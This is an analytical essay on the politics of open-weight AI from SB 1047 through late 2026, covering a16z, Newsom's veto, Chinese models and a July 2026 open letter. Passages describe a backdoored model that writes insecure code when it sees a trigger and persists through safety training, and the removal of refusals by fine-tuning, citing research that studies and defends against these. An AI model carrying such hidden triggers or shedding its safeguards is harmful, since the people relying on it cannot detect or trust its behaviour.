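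The prison claim came from a clause requiring developers to certify facts about a model's risks under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator had said that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this a scare tactic, because perjury requires a deliberate lie. a16z more carefully said that the bill would impose civil and "in some cases criminal" liability, which was true of an executive who lied. Ramaswamy added that officers would have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less useful. That was a reasonable objection to the certificates, but it wasn't evidence that people would go to prison for bad predictions. The August amendments removed the perjury clause.

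Opponents also said the shutdown duty would effectively ban open models, since a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener said he had never meant the duty to cover such copies and had already amended the bill to make this clear. Ramaswamy still read the draft as covering every copy of an original model and exempting only altered copies outside the developer's control. The final wording settled the matter by limiting the duty to a "covered model controlled by a developer".

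Ramaswamy also repeated Andreessen's argument that existing criminal laws cover the worst harms, though SB 1047 dealt with the precautions developers take before an attack. Wiener pointed out that victims can already sue a careless developer. Ramaswamy answered that contracts between developers and users limit many such claims, but a stranger hurt in an attack has signed no contract with the developer.

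Two other complaints from a16z match changes in the bill. The firm called the phrase "reasonable assurance" vague, and legislators replaced it with "reasonable care." a16z also feared that competitors could obtain confidential safety documents through public records requests, and the final text exempted safety plans and audit reports. These matches do not prove that a16z caused the changes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, credits Anthropic with many of the August amendments in his *Guide to SB 1047*. Anthropic had written that it would support the bill if legislators amended it.

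### Who answers for an altered copy?

The most serious objection was about what others might do to a model after its release. A developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause critical harm, and its safety plan had to address later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Open developers can't limit how others alter their models, as closed developers can, so they would have had to test each model as if someone had already removed its refusals.

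Suppose someone spends $1 million turning Meta's covered successor to Llama into a hacking tool and does $600 million of damage to a power grid. As Mowshowitz reads the bill, Meta remains responsible for any altered copy unless someone spends more than $10 million altering it. Meta would be liable only if the attorney general showed that it had failed to take reasonable care, but it would have to defend its judgment about everything a stranger might do with the weights.

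This burden falls more heavily on open models, so Wiener went too far in saying that the bill did "nothing to stifle" them. The bill could have stopped a company from releasing the weights of a very capable model while its competitors sold access to similar ones. But the heavier burden follows from a real difference, which is that anyone who downloads an open model's weights can remove its safeguards. If cheap fine-tuning can turn a model into a weapon, such safeguards offer little protection, and a rule that ignored this would fail in the cases that matter most.

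The final text also made the duty hard to interpret for developers deciding whether to publish weights. One clause counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the $1 million hacking tool. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains when an expensive fine-tune becomes a new covered model, and Mowshowitz assumes that everything cheaper remains the original developer's responsibility. The legal blog Inside Global Tech instead described fine-tuned derivatives as needing at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million. Legislators probably meant what Mowshowitz says.

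### Newsom's veto

By late August opposition had spread well beyond a16z. From the New World, a newsletter that campaigned against the bill, reported that more than 140 startups had signed a letter organized by Y Combinator. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) posted a letter that welcomed the August amendments but still found "substantial problems". In *Setting the Record Straight*, the bill's supporters denied House members' claim that the bill would slow open-source development. *Lies and deception*, an article attacking a16z's campaign, describes how Representative Nancy Pelosi cited House colleagues' objections and OpenAI then cited Pelosi. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so its opposition is hard to reconcile with the theory that large AI companies wanted the bill to protect them from open competitors.

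Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, without considering whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

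Newsom did not cite open source among his reasons for the veto. He did worry about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, as a16z did, and both disliked the bill's thresholds. But a16z feared that the bill would reach too many developers, while Newsom's complaint about small models could justify reaching more of them. He also rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" and said California could not wait for a catastrophe. A year later he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills on the most advanced models (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

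a16z therefore got the veto it had campaigned for, and its letters and campaign website are on record. How far they moved Newsom is unknown. He had also heard from OpenAI, Pelosi and many startups, and his stated reasons were mostly not the firm's.

### From Little Tech to the AI Action Plan

During the California fight, the founders also turned to national politics. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on July 5, 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, or "Little Tech". They repeated Andreessen's argument about regulatory capture and promised to support politicians who helped startups and oppose those who did not, regardless of their party or their views on other issues.

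Eleven days later they said on their podcast that they would back Donald Trump. Their reasons included AI, cryptocurrency and Biden's proposal to tax unrealized investment gains.

After the 2024 election, Andreessen said Biden officials had told him at a meeting that year that the government would let only a few large companies develop advanced AI, and that there was no point in funding AI startups. Former Biden officials dispute his account, and without a recording outsiders can't check it. The plan he described does not match the administration's published policy. In July 2024 the administration's NTIA recommended leaving open weights unrestricted, partly because they take control of the market away from a few large developers. An official may still have said something like what Andreessen remembers, but his account is weak evidence of what the government intended.

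Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. On July 23, 2025, his administration published its AI Action Plan, which encouraged open-source and open-weight AI. The plan argued that startups can adapt open models without depending on a closed provider, that academics need weights for research, and that open models could become world standards in business and science. It called for leading open models "founded on American values", left the decision to release a model to its developer, and proposed better access to computing power for startups and researchers.

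The plan's position on open weights is close to what a16z had been saying. The firm had sent the White House its recommendations for the plan, and Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, was by then a senior White House adviser on AI. This is better evidence of access than there is for the NTIA report or the veto, but it doesn't show that anyone took the passage on open weights from the firm. The administration also had its own reason to support open weights. Officials wanted the world to build on American technology, and they could no longer assume it would after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a model that competed with leading American ones in January 2025.

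## Chinese open models and the split over restrictions, August 2025 to December 2026

a16z's broader campaign in this period was for preemption, which means a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws. The department later intervened against Colorado's AI act, and a court blocked enforcement three days afterward, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Andreessen and Horowitz also gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million and ended the 2026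 midterms with just over $20 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, who lost a House primary to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. Groups linked to the network also spent $4.8 million backing a Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in November. Very little of this concerned open weights. The network's statement of aims, which Fortune (2025) quoted at its launch, doesn't mention them, and another of its largest donors is the president of OpenAI, which sells access to closed models. The two causes overlap where a state law covers open developers. Ramaswamy and Perault complained that early drafts of the RAISE Act would probably have bound open developers anywhere in the world.

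### Two closed models go offline

The first big federal intervention of 2026 affected closed models. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The White House had flagged a security vulnerability, but Anthropic disputed its severity. The models stayed offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

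In July CNBC reported that officials were also dictating which companies could use the newest American models. A White House official told the network that the government does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

The June shutdown gave supporters of open weights a good example of the risk of relying on a closed model. A hospital that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight through no fault of its own, while one running downloaded weights would have been unaffected. But if the officials were right about the danger, the shutdown also showed why a government might prefer closed models, since Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5, which nobody could have done with an open equivalent.

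### Kimi K3 and the Chinese exception

In mid-July Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivaled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. a16z had been worrying about Chinese open models for months. In April Ramaswamy and Perault had written that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. They also said that Chinese open models had made up as much as 30 percent of all AI use in some weeks of 2025, and that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times from one popular website.

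After Kimi K3's release, Trump administration officials discussed using procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings to keep American companies away from such models, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting. The Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies that stole American technology by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.

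In the argument over these limits, Casado and Verdon both treated Chinese models as a separate matter from American open source. This fits a16z's long-held position on China. In 2023, Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest AI risk, and the firm wants other countries to build on American models. Someone who holds those views can favor publishing American weights and still not want American companies to depend on Moonshot.

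The distinction is harder to reconcile with the firm's general principle. Ramaswamy and Perault told policymakers to "ban the bans" and not to prohibit the development or use of open-source tools. A rule that stopped an American company from running Kimi K3 would prohibit such use. Andreessen's demand for no regulatory barriers "whatsoever" also contained no exception for models trained abroad. Most of the benefits a16z describes, such as lower prices and control over one's own data, come from having the weights, regardless of where the model was trained.

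Verdon has a bigger problem if he opposes Chinese open models, because he thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power and wants capabilities to spread as evenly as possible. A free model that nearly matches the best American ones narrows that gap for everyone outside the leading labs, wherever it was developed. Verdon can object that Chinese models strengthen the Chinese state, but then he is arguing about which side should be ahead rather than for an even spread.

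The one good reason to treat foreign weights differently is that they may contain hidden behavior. Running a Chinese model on American servers keeps data out of China but doesn't remove that risk. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write insecure code when it saw a particular cue, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A buyer can't simply check Kimi K3 for such a cue, because the black-box problem is unsolved, contrary to Casado's 2023 claim, so the buyer has to decide how far to trust the developer.

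Dependence on Chinese models is a weaker reason for a ban. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, American companies would keep the models they already had and lack only later ones. That risk is a reason to build American alternatives.

### The letter of July 24

On July 24, 25 companies and organizations published an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The signatories included a16z, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed at first. OpenAI and Google joined that weekend. Willison (2026) wrote in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter had 235 signatories by August 2.

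In the letter, which appears in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories first argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. These users can save the most expensive models for the hardest problems. The signatories then argue that open weights create competition among cloud providers, chipmakers and application developers as well as among model developers, and that customers who hold the weights can keep their data, adapt the model and avoid dependence on one supplier. They ask the government to give startups and researchers computing power, to invest in shared training data and tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

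The claim about control is the strongest of these, and the June shutdown had just illustrated it. The claim about competition is more mixed. Free models put pressure on companies that sell access to closed ones, but they also increase demand for the chips and cloud services that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell, and all four companies signed. Forlini (2026) made a similar point about Nvidia in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, and suggested that OpenAI may have feared government control over releases.

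The letter does not mention China or Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. The omission let a firm like a16z defend open models without saying what should happen to Kimi K3.

The signatories also admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and others can't easily trace or reverse modified versions. They respond that defenders need access too.

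Horowitz defended open models two days later on his firm's podcast. According to a16z's summary, he considers open source critical for security, innovation and competition. He also discussed distillation and AI monopolies.

### The dispute over distillation

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. This takes much less computing than training from scratch. The signatories call distillation a widely used technique and ask officials not to confuse it with theft. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, and want targeted legal and commercial remedies for them.

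Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. Its critics reply that the practice is normal and that Anthropic is in a weak position to complain, having paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

Distillation also complicates a16z's argument about competition. Suppose a lab spends $500 million on a model, and a rival copies most of its abilities for $20 million and publishes the weights. Users benefit greatly, since they get a nearly leading model for the cost of running it, but the first lab has less reason to spend another $500 million. Open developers who rely heavily on distillation need closed labs to keep advancing, so they can't replace those labs as a source of new abilities.

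### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The letter argues that because attackers already use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix weaknesses first. That is true, but defenders don't always need the weights. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar program called Daybreak. Such programs can give defenders a head start, while publishing the weights gives defenders and attackers the same tool on the same day.

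Open-weight models do help defenders whom these programs leave out, including small companies and people whose code is too sensitive to send to a supplier. Open-weight models would also have kept working in June. The signatories are right that a few closed models are single points of failure.

They also argue that a wide community can study an open model and develop safeguards for it. This works well for ordinary software because most users want the fix and install it. But a person who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install a safer version, so public study of an open model may do more to improve the next model than to make the released one safe.

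Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 27 company post that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, had accused the company of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with much of the letter. He said a ban on American companies using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but do nothing about terrorists or the Chinese military, whom it would not cover.

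Amodei rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defense would take years even in the best case. The delay comes from trials, factories and delivery, and giving defenders the model shortens only part of it.

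Amodei proposes three measures instead of a ban: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would be harder on developers of open models. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters, limit who uses it and try again. If an open model fails because fine-tuning makes it dangerous, the developer may have no option but to keep the weights private. The test would then amount to a ban on releasing that model, though one based on evidence about it. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

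### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

The blogger Scott Alexander, who worries about AI takeover, reached a different conclusion in his August Astral Codex Ten post, *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He doubts that open weights can last, because people will eventually use them to do serious harm, but he opposes putting political effort into a ban now. He argues that governments seldom act before a disaster and often overreact after one, so he would save preemptive action for dangers that could not be stopped once they appeared. He includes AI takeover among these, but not criminal misuse of open models.

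His argument is fairly persuasive for hacking. Criminals might do billions of dollars in damage, but governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. Most have killed nobody, and AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would lead to restrictions before a large one became possible.

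Alexander himself gives the best counterargument, that attacks are rare and AI improves fast. If attempts happen at random about once every three years, the chance of none in a given year is e^(−1/3), or about 72 percent. That is also the chance of getting no warning if models go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold in that year. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier. If they rose to one a year, the chance of no warning would fall to about 37 percent, which is still high when a later attack could kill millions.

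A warning would also come after people had downloaded the model that caused it. The government could stop American developers from releasing a stronger one, but the first would remain available, and Chinese developers could ignore the rule. Alexander's plan is safest if open models improve in small steps.

He also takes the case for open weights seriously. A person can own an open model outright, whereas a customer of a closed lab depends on the lab's rules. He thinks that independence is worth some risk.

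### What researchers have measured

Alexander relies on a gap of about six months between the best closed and open models, which he says would give people time to prepare. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the average gap was about three months, based on when closed and open models reached the same level on an index combining many benchmarks. In 2024 it had estimated a lag of about a year, using different measures. Benchmark results can overstate the ability of a model whose developer trained it with those tests in mind, so the gap in practical work may be longer.

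Whether open models trail closed ones by three months or six could matter a great deal. Suppose a new closed model finds 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and programmers can fix 50 a week. If an equally capable open model arrives after 13 weeks, they will have fixed 650, and attackers can look for the other 350. If it arrives after 26 weeks, they will have fixed all 1,000 with six weeks to spare. The lag protects people only if defenders get the closed model promptly and use the time. Amodei's proposals on chips and distillation would probably lengthen the lag.

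OpenAI tested a different part of the argument before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They fine-tuned it on biology tasks, with access to web browsing, and on hacking challenges. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. It may have added slightly, but not substantially, to what people could already do in biology with other open models. These results helped persuade OpenAI to release the weights.

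The study tested marginal risk well because the researchers assumed that someone would remove the safeguards. It also supports releasing that particular model. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result is weak evidence about the risk of releasing a model as capable as those of late 2026.

Refusals added at the end of training are usually easy to remove from open models, but developers may be able to make the models safer by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering material related to biological weapons out of the data for some of them. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of such material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could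 withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing required.

This is the most encouraging result for people who want open models to remain legal, because the protection stays with the weights after a download. But the models were far smaller than the leading open ones, and they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The method would also be harder to apply to hacking, because attacking software takes so many of the same skills as writing it. And it offers no protection when a developer chooses not to filter.

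### No ban by December 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States had not banned Chinese open models. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had also not put their developers on the Entity List over distillation by October. That month, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

On November 20 Reuters reported that officials were considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The story, in AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), cites Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service agent. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support. Two House committee chairmen were already investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, whose coding tool Cursor includes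 a model built on a version of Kimi. DoorDash and SpaceX, which bought Anysphere, had signed the July letter.

A disclosure rule would be much easier to reconcile with a16z's position than a ban. A company could comply by adding a sentence to its website, and anyone could still download the weights. The rule might embarrass companies out of using the models, as officials intend, but it would also give customers information they may want.

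The administration acted more firmly on chips. In November it issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rules resemble the first of Amodei's three proposals and do not restrict published weights.

Huang, the letter's best-known advocate, resigned from Nvidia on November 12 after a two-week scandal, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, stepped in while the board looked for a successor, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*. Reuters linked the scandal, which involved an alleged Chinese spy, to renewed calls in Washington for a tougher line on China, but did not report any break among the letter's signatories.
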